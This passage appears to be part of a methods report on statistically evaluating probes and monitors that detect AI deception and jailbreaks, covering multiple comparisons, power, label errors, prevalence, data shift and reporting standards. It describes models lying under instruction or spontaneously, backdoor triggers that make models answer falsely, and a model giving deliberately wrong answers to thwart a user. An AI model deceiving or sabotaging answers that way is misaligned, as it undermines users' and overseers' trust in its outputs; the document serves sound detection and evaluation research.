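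The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, k. The Šidák correction uses 1 − 0.95^(1/k), which is slightly less strict and is exact for independent tests. For 32 tests, both require a p-value of about 0.16%. With 50 positives and 100 negatives, the best probe would then need an AUROC of about 0.65 to be significantly better than chance, compared with 0.58 for a single probe.

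With k comparisons, Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 5%/k, the next smallest with 5%/(k − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. Suppose five probes are each compared with a baseline, giving p-values of 0.4%, 1.2%, 1.5%, 4% and 30%. The Bonferroni limit is 1%, which only one probe meets. Holm's limits for the first four are 1%, 1.25%, 1.67% and 2.5%, so three probes pass. Holm's method protects against false positives as well as Bonferroni does and never finds fewer differences.

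All three corrections are stricter than necessary when the probes are highly correlated. The Romano–Wolf method accounts for this correlation by resampling the transcripts, recalculating all the comparisons together, and recording the largest test statistic that chance produces. If the comparisons rise and fall together, that maximum is lower and the test is less strict. For 32 useless probes with a correlation of 0.9, using the true correlation would lower the AUROC threshold from 0.65 to about 0.61. After each rejection, the method repeats the calculation for the remaining comparisons.

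Zapf and colleagues use the same idea to test several markers against a minimum AUROC. Their method estimates the correlations between the markers' AUROCs and widens the intervals only as much as those correlations require. It includes a version for small samples and high AUROCs.

Arawjo's simulations with 3 to 20 systems led to these default methods for paired yes-or-no outcomes in evalstats:

| Purpose | Recommended method |
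|---|---|
| Interval for one difference | Bonett–Price |
| p-value for one difference | McNemar mid-p |
| Intervals for several differences | Bonett–Price with the Šidák correction |
| p-values for several differences, 30 items or more | Romano–Wolf |
| p-values for several differences, fewer than 30 items | Shaffer's method |

Shaffer's method is a version of Holm's for comparing every pair of systems. It uses the fact that if systems A and B differ, system C can't be equal to both, which limits how many null hypotheses can be true at once. Arawjo also prefers Shaffer's method at any sample size if one system has fewer than five cases of its rarer outcome, because Romano–Wolf can then give too many false positives. Good detectors often make this few errors. The hypothetical probe has only two misses, so Romano–Wolf would be unsafe for its FNR.

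Simple corrections such as Holm and Bonferroni can be very conservative in small samples. In Arawjo's synthetic data with 50 yes-or-no items, both had a family-wise error rate of 1.8%, well below the permitted 5%. The package compares averages such as detection rates, so these recommendations don't cover AUROC.

### A paper that reports the best layer

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave language models multi-step arithmetic problems, replaced one of the earlier answers with a wrong one, and trained probes to detect the corrupted context. For each model, they tested every layer, including the embedding layer, with two ways of combining activations across tokens, so a 36-layer model had 74 candidates. They scored each candidate by its average AUROC in five-fold cross-validation and reported the highest, which was above 0.98 for all five model variants.

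The reported score therefore comes from the same folds used to choose the layer, so it is slightly too high. But the probes clearly do better than chance, and the search can't explain a result this strong. With 500 clean and 500 corrupted prompts, the best of 74 independent useless probes would score about 0.54 on average.

The evidence that the probes beat a simple baseline is weaker. Goel and colleagues compared them with six measures of the model's uncertainty, such as the entropy of its predictions, and none of the reported measures exceeded an AUROC of 0.70. But these measures don't use the text directly. The corrupted prompts contain a wrong number that the clean ones don't, so a classifier that reads the text might also do well. Goel and colleagues acknowledge such cues, and they tested the probes on types of error absent from the training data.

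The probes are not good enough to warn of wrong final answers, because their AUROC for predicting whether the corrupted step would lead to one was close to 0.5. Goel and colleagues also used the probes to choose between alternative continuations. On Llama-3.1-8B, this corrected four wrong answers and made no correct ones wrong. McNemar's test on this 4-to-0 split gives an exact p-value of 12.5% and a mid-p of 6.3%. The intervention may help, but four changed answers are too few to show it.

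### How many positives to plan for

The power of a study is the probability that it will support a true claim. Supporting a claim that the FNR is below 5% takes at least 59 positives, and with only 59 the detector must miss none. A detector with a true FNR of 2% has a 30% chance (0.98^59) of missing none, so the study would fail to support the claim 70% of the time.

The table shows the probability of success for several designs. Each allows the largest number of misses that still supports an FNR below 5%.

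| Positives | Misses allowed | Power if true FNR is 1% | Power if true FNR is 2% | Power if true FNR is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 30% | 17% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% | 44% | 23% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% | 55% | 28% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% | 70% | 37% |
| 234 | 6 | 99% | 81% | 44% |

Many fields aim for a power of 80%. If a detector's true FNR is 2%, a study needs about 234 positives to reach that power, four times the minimum. If the true FNR is 3%, it needs more than 600. These figures are for independent positives, so a study with several transcripts per template needs more.

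The power of a comparison with a baseline depends on how often the two detectors disagree. At the 5% level, the McNemar mid-p test can't give a significant result with fewer than five disagreements, however many transcripts both detectors catch. Suppose the true rates match the worked example, where the probe alone catches 14% of positives and the baseline alone catches 2%. A new study would then find a significant difference only 57% of the time with 50 positives, and about 86% of the time with 100.

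Researchers can estimate these rates from a pilot study, but only roughly if the pilot is small, and the final test should not include the pilot data. If they can't obtain enough positives, they can plan a more modest claim, such as an FNR below 10%, before they see the results.

### Stricter thresholds and preregistration

Some methodologists want stronger evidence than a p-value below 5%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a p-value below 0.5% for novel claims, and labels such as "suggestive" or "strong" instead of "significant" and "non-significant". The guidelines cover experiments on how AI affects people's performance and exclude benchmark evaluations. Nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

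Under this standard, the minimum number of positives needed to show that a detector's FNR is below 5%, with no misses allowed, would rise from 59 to 104. A detector with a true FNR of 2% would pass that test only 12% of the time. The mid-p of 3.9% in the worked example would count as suggestive at best. A strict threshold is reasonable for a first claim that a new kind of probe detects deception, because other researchers will build on it. For a decision about whether to deploy a detector, the acceptable risk should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, including the mistake of rejecting a detector that would have helped.

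A stricter threshold also doesn't correct for an unreported search. If researchers try 32 independent useless probes and report only the best, that probe will have a p-value below 0.5% about 15% of the time. Readers can correct for the search only if they know how many probes the researchers tried.

Preregistration provides that information. Researchers publish a dated plan before they collect or open the test data, and the plan for a detection experiment should fix:

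- the claim, and the minimum performance it requires
- the baseline
- the list of candidate probes and the rule for choosing between them
- the rule for setting the threshold
- the independent unit and the number of positives
- the number of misses allowed, and when data collection stops
- the test, and any correction for several comparisons

The plan is useful only if researchers report the outcome whatever it is. Goel and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that a probe signal lasting several steps would predict failure better than a single high peak. Persistence did not separate correct from incorrect answers, and they reported the hypothesis as refuted. Researchers can still explore the data after the planned test, but they need new positives to confirm anything they find that way.

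## Wrong labels, rare positives and shifted data: errors that a confidence interval does not include

A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, so even a preregistered test with enough positives can give a badly wrong result. The interval is valid only if every label is correct and the test uses the same kinds of transcript that the detector will be used on.

A larger sample doesn't help when these assumptions fail. Suppose a probe has a true FNR of 4% and a true FPR of 12%, but a tenth of the transcripts labelled deceptive are really ordinary honest ones. The probe rightly raises no alarm on 88% of these, and the researchers count each one as a miss:

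observed FNR = 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 88% = 12.4%

With 5,000 positives, the 95% interval would be about 11.5% to 13.3%. It is narrow, but its centre is three times the true rate.

### Wrong labels among 50 positives

The table shows how the hypothetical probe's result, 2 misses in 50, would change if the researchers corrected different labelling errors.

| Labels that were wrong | Misses after correction | FNR | 95% Wilson interval |
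|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 in 50 | 4.0% | 1.1% to 13.5% |
| Both misses were honest | 0 in 48 | 0% | 0% to 7.4% |
| 20 of the 48 detections were only role-play | 2 in 30 | 6.7% | 1.8% to 21.3% |
| 2 of the 88 honest transcripts without an alarm were deceptive | 4 in 52 | 7.7% | 3.0% to 18.2% |

Wrong labels among the detections affect the false negative rate (FNR) least. If 5 of the 48 detections were wrong, the FNR would rise only to 4.4%, whereas two wrong labels among the 88 supposedly honest transcripts would nearly double the original rate.

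A fair check of the labels covers a random sample of all 150 transcripts, and the people who do it shouldn't know which ones raised an alarm. Researchers who see only two misses will be tempted to reread just those two transcripts and drop any that turn out to be honest, but that can only lower the FNR or leave it unchanged.

Research on human lies has the same problem. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) is a meta-analysis of software that tries to detect lies in speech or writing. In 75 reports, about a quarter of the total, researchers had inferred who was lying from ad hoc criteria that were plausible at best. Reported accuracy was about 5.7 percentage points higher where nobody could verify the truth than where the labels were clear and verifiable. One possible reason is that experiments that assign people to lie or tell the truth separate the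 two more clearly than real life does.

### Correcting a judge's labels with a human sample

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects a rate that comes from a language-model judge's labels. It uses a small random sample of human labels to estimate the judge's average error and subtracts it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimate for a yes-or-no label as

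corrected rate = judge's rate on the large set − average of (judge's label − human label) on the small set

Suppose a deployed probe has raised 1,100 alarms, and researchers want to know what share of them are real deception. People label a random sample of 100, and the judge labels all 1,100. In the sample, the judge calls 32 transcripts deceptive and people call 24 deceptive. The judge wrongly calls 10 transcripts deceptive and misses 2 deceptive ones, so its rate is 8 percentage points too high. It calls 30% of the other 1,000 transcripts deceptive, and subtracting the 8 points gives a corrected rate of 22%.

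The correction works because both sets come from the same population. As *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains, the judge's average label then has the same expected value in each, so its bias cancels. The remaining uncertainty has two parts, one for each set:

variance = p(1 − p)/n + (variance of the judge's errors)/m

Here p is the judge's rate, n is the size of the large set and m is the number of human labels. In the example, this is 0.00021 + 0.00114, so most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 human labels.

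| Method | Share of alarms that are correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels alone | 30% | 27.2% to 32.8% |
| Human labels alone | 24% | 16.7% to 33.2% |
| PPI | 22% | 14.8% to 29.2% |

The judge's own interval is the narrowest, but only because it leaves out the judge's errors.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's labels less weight when they are less accurate. Arawjo uses a formula for the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a judge:

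effective human labels = m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

N is the total number of items, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. In the example, ρ² is 0.52, and the 100 human labels combined with the judge's labels give the same precision as about 189 human labels alone. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 too poor to use. At a ρ² of 0.4, 30 human labels and 300 judge scores give the same precision as only about 47 human labels.

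The evalstats package applies this correction automatically. It reports no PPI results with fewer than 15 human labels per condition, and Arawjo advises at least 30. People must label a random sample, not the cases that look interesting or easy. Researchers must also write and adjust the judge's prompt using other data, since a judge tuned on the human-labelled sample will make fewer errors there than elsewhere.

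If the judge agrees with all the human labels in a small sample, the estimated error and its estimated variance are both zero. The same problem arises when a detector has no misses. Arawjo suggests adding two artificial disagreements for each condition, one in each direction.

PPI is less useful for estimating an FNR when deception is rare. If 1% of transcripts are deceptive, a random sample of 100 contains one on average, so it gives almost no information about the judge's errors on deceptive transcripts. PPI also treats the human labels as correct, so if people can't tell deception from role-play by reading a transcript, the corrected rate will include their mistakes.

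### Why high agreement is not enough

Researchers often check a judge against a few human labels, report high agreement, and then run ordinary tests on the judge's labels. Arawjo simulated this practice for comparisons between systems that did not differ, so any significant difference was a false positive, which should happen 5% of the time.

For ratings from 1 to 5, the false-positive rate was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several common measures, a level that researchers usually call almost perfect. It returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For yes-or-no labels, higher agreement reduced the false-positive rate, but the rate was still about 37% at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

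A judge may have little random error but consistently prefer one system's style. Low random error leads to high agreement with people, but it also makes a small bias more likely to produce a statistically significant difference between systems.

Arawjo also found a false difference in real data. Six language models scored 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics. Their average score agreed with human ratings of 30 essays per topic with a kappa of 0.66. An ordinary test on the models' scores found a clear difference between topics (p = 0.00019), although trained raters' scores for all the essays showed none (p = 0.47). The models had overrated one topic by 0.15 points and underrated another by 0.06. After correction with PPI, the p-value was 0.31. When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random choices of essays for human rating, the corrected test found a difference in 5.0%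 of the repeats.

A comparison between an activation probe and a text classifier could fail in the same way. If the judge that supplies the labels reads only the text, it may miss the same subtle lies as the text classifier. The classifier's misses would then be scored as correct, and the probe's correct detections would be scored as false alarms.

### Precision when positives are rare

A test set can have correct labels and still contain an unrealistic mix of cases. In the running example, a third of the transcripts are deceptive. The share of deceptive transcripts, called the prevalence, may be far lower in a deployed system, and this changes the fraction of alarms that are correct.

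Let π be the prevalence. The detector correctly flags a share π × TPR of all transcripts and wrongly flags a share (1 − π) × FPR. The share of alarms that are correct, called precision, is therefore

precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

Suppose 1% of 10,000 transcripts are deceptive. The hypothetical probe has a TPR of 96%, so it catches 96 of the 100 deceptive transcripts. Its FPR is 12%, so it also flags 1,188 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 96 of the 1,284 transcripts it flags are deceptive, a precision of about 7.5%, compared with 80% on the test set.

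The table shows precision for a TPR of 96% at two false-positive rates.

| Prevalence | FPR 12% | FPR 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (the test set) | 80% | 98% |
| 10% | 47% | 91% |
| 1% | 7.5% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 8.8% |

The second column overstates precision, because a stricter threshold would also catch less deception. If the TPR fell to 72%, as in the earlier example with normally distributed scores, precision at 1% prevalence would be 42% instead of 49%.

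When positives are rare, precision depends much more on the FPR than on the FNR. At 1% prevalence, the probe's precision falls from 12.2% to 4.7% across the FPR's 95% interval of 7.0% to 19.8%, but only from 7.7% to 6.8% across the FNR's interval.

Researchers usually don't know the prevalence, and they can't estimate it reliably from the number of alarms. At 1% prevalence, the probe flags 12.8% of all transcripts. Researchers who knew the FPR exactly could calculate the prevalence correctly from that figure, but if they estimated the FPR at 11% instead of 12%, they would get a prevalence of about 2.2%.

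Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured how precision changes between settings by running the same detector on three sets of candidate times. The detector searched US stock-index futures prices for sudden moves after economic announcements. They used official calendars to check which detections were real.

| Candidate times | Number | Prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
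| Scheduled US central bank statements | 140 | 100% | 100% |
| First Fridays of the month, for jobs reports | 200 | 82% | 91.0% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month, for inflation reports | 1,569 | 10.5% | 18.3% |

Averaging the precision of the first two sets would give an estimate of 95.5% for the third, five times the true figure, while the formula predicted 17.7%. The first set contained no negatives, so it gave no information about the FPR and could not have revealed the problem.

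The detector was unusually bad because a coding error made it accept about 36% of ordinary price movements. Huang and colleagues calculated this FPR from the error itself. The formula's success is also less impressive because they used each set's own prevalence and TPR. Their counts imply a TPR of 90% on the central bank statements but only about two-thirds on the other two sets, so a prediction that carried over the TPR as well would have been less accurate.

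### Thresholds from curated prompts

The precision formula uses the FPR and TPR in the new setting, which may also differ from the test results. If ordinary users' harmless prompts tend to score higher than the calibration prompts, a threshold set for a 5% FPR will flag more than 5% of the users' harmless prompts. This may have happened with Gao's threshold for AgentDojo, which was meant to keep the FPR to at most 10% but gave 18.7% on test cases.

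Tehabsim and colleagues tested how shifted data affects jailbreak detectors. They set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then measured the FPR on 500 prompts each from ToxicChat and WildChat, which contain real users' messages to chatbots. They tested an activation probe, three other detectors that use a model's internal signals, and a simple measure of how unusual the text is. Each ran on four language models, making 20 combinations.

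On WildChat, the FPR was above 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations. On ToxicChat, MTK, a detector that compares each prompt's activations with those of reference prompts, had FPRs from 11.6% to 27.2%. Chance in the choice of 200 calibration prompts could explain rates up to about 9%, but most combinations were above that, even after a correction for multiple comparisons. Calibrating MTK on equally small samples from ToxicChat gave lower FPRs, so the high rates were at least partly due to the source of the calibration prompts.

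This is partly because Dolly prompts were also among the harmless examples used to build MTK and train the activation probe. Both gave Dolly prompts lower scores than real users' prompts, which made the thresholds too low.

Tehabsim and colleagues then set the thresholds on ToxicChat prompts instead. The table shows the activation probe's results. Detection is the average TPR over 12 jailbreak families.

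| Model | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | FPR on WildChat, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The new thresholds lowered the probe's FPR on other ToxicChat prompts to between 2.8% and 5%, but detection fell by 20 to 36 percentage points. The high detection rates had depended on far more false alarms than the researchers intended. With a 1% limit on the FPR, none of the detectors that use internal signals had an average detection rate above 41.6%.

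The mix of attacks can also change. With a ToxicChat threshold, MTK on Mistral caught every prompt from the SAA jailbreak family but only 10.8% of those from the AutoDAN family. Its FNR could therefore be anywhere from 0% to at least 89%, depending on which attacks people use. An interval around the average over 12 families doesn't account for a different mix.

Real traffic is a better source of calibration prompts, but it also has label problems. ToxicChat and WildChat can't represent every deployed system, and the harmless labels in WildChat came from software. If 2 of every 100 supposedly harmless calibration prompts are really attacks with very high scores, a threshold set to flag 5 of the 100 will catch those 2 attacks and only 3 harmless prompts. The threshold is then higher than intended, so the detector misses more attacks. When Tehabsim and colleagues removed WildChat prompts with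 obvious signs of a jailbreak, the FPRs barely changed.

### Testing on sources the detector has not seen

Researchers can estimate the effect of a shift by training on all their datasets but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this for a probe, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text, and merging two closely related datasets.

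The probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset appears in both training and test data, and 0.912 on unseen datasets. The DeLong interval for the lower figure was 0.911 to 0.915, so the drop was about 20 times the interval's width. Across the four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

Eleven of the datasets each contained only attacks or only harmless prompts. A probe could therefore learn to recognise the dataset instead of the attack, and another classifier could identify the dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. This can't fully explain the gap, which also appeared on datasets with both kinds of prompt. Seven standard methods for making classifiers work on new sources did not close the gap.

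The average also hides large differences between sources. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the attacks in the InjecAgent dataset, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none. The sample size for a claim about new sources is 17 datasets, however many prompts they contain.

Testing on held-out sources can show that a detector has failed to generalise, but good results don't guarantee that it will work in use. If the datasets' creators used similar methods, the unseen dataset may still resemble the training data. Fomin also warns that the test doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the detector, new families of attack, or later changes in users' prompts.

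### Staged deception and natural deception

Deception experiments mostly lack the most important source of positives, models that deceive for their own reasons. Nearly all their positives are staged, and a detector that catches staged deception may miss these models.

Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether the system prompts in MASK, the honesty benchmark, were likely to come from real use. All except Gemma found most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who had probably written a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered that it was an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the questions themselves may have made the models suspicious, so the results don't prove that the models saw the scenarios as fictional while answering them.

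A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They think the prompt really changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake, and a detector is right not to flag it.

In another test, a user asked a multiple-choice biology question and said that a correct answer would help to build a bioweapon. The test was meant to count a wrong answer as deception. But Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan, so these answers were hardly deceptive.

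Some probes may detect how a test was staged rather than deception. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that one type of probe detected whether a model was working under deceptive instructions, not whether it had carried out the deception. Such a probe could still warn of intent, but it can't tell successful deception from failed deception. It might have a low FNR on instructed lies but miss every lie a model tells without instructions.

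One way to investigate this is to train probes on one kind of deception and test them on the other. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on instructed deception and tested them on cases where models deceived without being told to, such as simulated insider trading. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes experiments in both directions. But even the "spontaneous" examples may be staged. In the insider-trading case, the model plays a trading bot with an elaborate persona, and Smith and colleagues doubt that this counts as real deception.

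Other ways to obtain positives have their own problems:

- A model's written reasoning sometimes states an intention to deceive, which makes the label clear. But a detector tested only on these cases may be detecting the statement, and could miss deception that the model doesn't write down.
- Researchers can train a model to deceive, but it may learn a fixed response to a trigger instead of a strategy.
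- Deception that arises in ordinary use would be the most relevant, but it is often harder to label because there are more possible explanations for what the model did.

Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple, staged lies might also work on strategic deception, but they object that nobody can yet test whether it does. The hypothetical probe's upper limit of 13.5% therefore applies only to the kind of deception its researchers staged. The researchers have no sample of strategic deception in natural settings, so they can't calculate an FNR or a confidence interval for it.

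## What to report, and how current safety evaluations compare

Readers can allow for related prompts, doubtful labels and staged deception only if researchers report them. A summary such as "AUROC 0.98, FNR 4%, FPR 12%, on 150 transcripts" omits all three. Medical researchers, machine-learning conferences and several governments have published reporting standards that would fill some of these gaps, though none of these standards is specific to detectors of unsafe AI behaviour.

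### Checklists in medicine and machine learning

The closest match for detection experiments is STARD 2015 (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies), a 30-item checklist for papers that evaluate a medical diagnostic test. Under STARD, researchers should explain each threshold and say whether they set it in advance, explain how they chose the sample size and selected the patients, and print a table of test results against true diagnoses. They should also give a measure of precision, such as a 95% confidence interval, for each estimate of accuracy. A paper on a deception probe could follow these items almost unchanged. STARD-AI, a 2025 extension for tests that use AI, calls for more detail about the data, the AI system and possible bias.

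A checklist doesn't guarantee good practice. The first version of STARD appeared in 2003, but Arredondo Montero found in 2025 that researchers still frequently choose a threshold and evaluate it on the same data. The review doesn't count such studies or compare papers from before and after STARD, so it can't show how much the checklist has helped. Arredondo Montero recommends that authors state whether they fixed the threshold in advance, justify it, test it on independent data and report performance at other thresholds.

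NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to submit a checklist with every paper. They must state whether the paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance, but they may answer "no", and the checklist sets no minimum sample size. Under the instructions, authors should explain how they calculated the error bars and avoid symmetric ones that include impossible values, such as negative error rates. The Wald interval for the hypothetical probe's FNR is an example, because its lower bound was −1.4%.

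### Guidance from governments

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as voluntary advice on choosing and running benchmarks and on analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the reporting part in detail. The NIST draft asks evaluators to analyse uncertainty, to consider publishing results for each test item as well as totals, and to qualify their claims.

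The draft also distinguishes two sources of random variation. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, and a different set of questions would have produced a different score. Both can affect a detector's results. Unlike an activation probe, a language-model monitor may score the same transcript differently each time, so researchers should report how many times they ran the monitor.

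The Princeton University researchers also want evaluators to report how results vary between runs on each task. They ran each task five times in their own study of 14 AI models. An average can't show whether a system always fails on the same tasks or on different ones each time. Running a monitor several times would catch more transcripts if it misses different ones on each run, but not if it always misses the same ones.

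Another NIST document, AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A report on a detector should say which of these its error rates describe. NIST is extending its guidance to other kinds of test, and in November 2026 it requested comments on a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

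The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published through ISED, the federal department for innovation, proposes that almost all evaluations include confidence intervals. It also recommends that evaluators disclose how far people checked any automated scoring, the prompt and version of any model used as a judge, and any relationship with the developer. The guidance doesn't mention decision thresholds, which detectors need, unlike most benchmarks of knowledge or skill.

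ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. ISED doesn't name the method, but the Wilson formula gives these limits. It mistakenly explains the interval as a forecast, the range of scores to expect if evaluators repeated the test with similar questions.

ISED then compares this model with one that scores 87, and suggests that because their intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think the second is better. That conclusion is right here, since even if the second model correctly answered every question the first did and four more, McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of 12.5%. But intervals can overlap even when a difference is statistically significant. If the second model had scored 90, its interval would be 83% to 94%, which still overlaps with the first model's. Yet if it had correctly answered every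 question the first did and seven more, the p-value would be 1.6%. Evaluators who report intervals should therefore also test differences on the paired results.

Canada and the United States also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member network of governments that published joint advice in July 2026. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends a power analysis to check whether a benchmark has enough items. When evaluators adjust their procedure between runs, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. They should also compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

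These recommendations suit detection experiments well, but the document mainly covers tests of what a model can do, using existing benchmarks. It excludes the interpretation of results, adversarial tests of safeguards, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Anyone testing a deception probe has to work out what each of these involves.

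### What evaluations report in practice

In 2024, Miller wrote that error bars were "noticeably absent" from question-and-answer evaluations of language models. Papers often printed the highest score in bold without testing whether it differed significantly from the others.

Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics. The finding appears to come from *Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 review of 445 benchmarks by Andrew Bean and colleagues. It covers benchmark papers in general, so the share among detection papers could be higher or lower. It also doesn't show whether the 16% used suitable methods.

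The software may partly explain this. Arawjo found that almost no tools for small evaluations quantify uncertainty. Two widely used commercial tools don't, and neither does an earlier tool of Arawjo's own, which draws bar charts without error bars. The government guidance calls for intervals but seldom specifies which formula to use for a test with only 30 items.

A paper may report impressive error rates without giving enough information to check them. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning*, tried to recover the FPR and TPR from 21 articles on detecting network intrusions. They found methodological details for 15 of the articles but could place results on a common chart for only five, which supplied 24 operating points.

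Most of the 24 points had further problems:

- Ten came from results that the original article described as training results.
- Four came from an article whose researchers had adjusted their method after looking at the test results.
- Four came from tables that gave percentages without class sizes, so nobody can calculate a confidence interval from them.

That left six points, and Fernández-Barrios and colleagues could not confirm that the test examples behind them were independent. In one of the source articles for these points, a detector raised 12 false alarms on 6,000 harmless cases, an FPR of 0.2%. The article reported 4,000 attacks, but the entries in its attack table added up to 3,985. The TPR is 99.8% if the missing 15 were all detected, and slightly over 99.4% if they were all missed.

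The difference is small here, but with 50 positives, 15 unexplained cases would make the false negative rate meaningless. The 21 articles show why a report needs raw counts and a clear statement of which data the counts came from. The articles come from a narrow field, so they don't show how common these faults are in AI safety.

### Two papers on detecting deception

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma et al., 2026) tested a detector that needs no access to a model's activations. Researchers asked language models to rate how likely each of their own answers was to be true, and treated a low rating as a sign of deception. The highest AUROC was 0.99 when researchers had told the model to give a false answer, and 0.89 when the model deceived without being told to.

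Asad and colleagues compared six signals, such as the model's stated belief and its willingness to defend the answer, on several models and sets of questions. The two headline "up to" figures are the best results for one signal, so a reader should expect somewhat lower values in a new test.

The number of positives also depends on how often each model deceives. With a neutral prompt, Qwen3-32B gave deceptive answers to about 90 (27%) of 334 questions from the honesty benchmark MASK. On a set of that size, an AUROC of 0.89 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.83 to 0.93, using the Hanley–McNeil variance and the logit scale. GPT-OSS-20B deceived on only about 27 (8%) of the same questions, so its results are less certain. The paper's usable sample counts are in an appendix, but they should appear beside each AUROC.

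Another language model, GPT-5-Nano, labelled each answer after reading it and the reasoning behind it. Compared with human labels, its labels had an F1 score of 0.916 for deceptive answers. F1 combines precision and recall, and if the two were equal, about one in twelve answers labelled deceptive would be honest. If those answers scored like other honest ones, no detector could have an AUROC above 0.96 on these labels. A result of 0.99 therefore suggests that the labels were more accurate in that setting, or that GPT-5-Nano and the detector made some of the same mistakes. The first explanation is plausible because false answers are easier to recognise when the model has been told to give them.

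The paper's handling of exclusions is a good example to follow. In one experiment, Asad and colleagues used models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a trigger appeared, such as an informal greeting. They wanted to include only models in which the trigger worked, so before looking at the models' ratings, they required at least 90% accuracy without the trigger and at most 60% with it. Six of twelve combinations of model and trigger qualified, and the paper describes the excluded ones in an appendix. If the researchers had chosen the six after seeing the ratings, they could have kept the combinations in which their detector worked best.

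Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained activation probes on one set of lies and tested them on four others. The main table covers seven kinds of probe at two depths in one model, which makes 56 AUROCs. Half of them are below 0.5. The highest is 1.00, from a probe trained on part of the same test set to estimate the best possible result. The highest among the other probes is 0.84. Reporting only the 0.84 would have given a very different impression, so printing the whole table was the right choice.

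The same table gives each probe's recall, the share of lies it caught, at a default threshold of 0.5. It has no FPRs and no confidence intervals. These four results show how little recall means on its own:

| Probe | Type of lie in the test set | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question, early layer | Claiming a false identity | 0.54 | 100% |
| Mass-mean, later layer | Claiming a false identity | 0.44 | 90% |
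| Logistic regression, later layer | Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.31 | 76% |
| Mass-mean, early layer | Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.62 | 0% |

The probe that caught every lie had an AUROC of 0.54, so it ranked answers barely better than chance. That AUROC also implies a minimum FPR. Because all the lies scored above the threshold, every honest answer below the threshold also scored below every lie. If more than 54% of the honest answers had been below the threshold, the AUROC would have been higher than 0.54. Allowing for rounding, the probe must have flagged at least 45% of honest answers. The mass-mean probe with a recall of 0% ranked answers better, but none or almost none of the lies scored above 0.5.

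Moustafa and colleagues didn't choose the default threshold of 0.5 from the test data, so a binomial interval for recall would be valid if the test answers were independent. But 0.5 has no fixed meaning for these probes, because they were trained on individual tokens and then applied to activations averaged over a whole answer, on a different type of lie. Setting the threshold on separate honest answers and measuring the FPR on the test set would have made the recall figures useful.

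### A minimum report

A short list of facts would have answered most of the questions about these papers. The table shows a minimum report, filled in for the hypothetical probe. The entries reuse details from earlier examples and add a few new details, such as the exclusions.

| Item | Entry for the hypothetical probe | Reason to report it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 2 misses in 50 deceptive transcripts; 12 false alarms in 100 honest ones | Readers can calculate their own intervals |
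| Independent units | 10 deceptive templates with 5 transcripts each, both misses from the same template; 100 separate honest tasks | 50 related transcripts may be worth only 17 independent ones |
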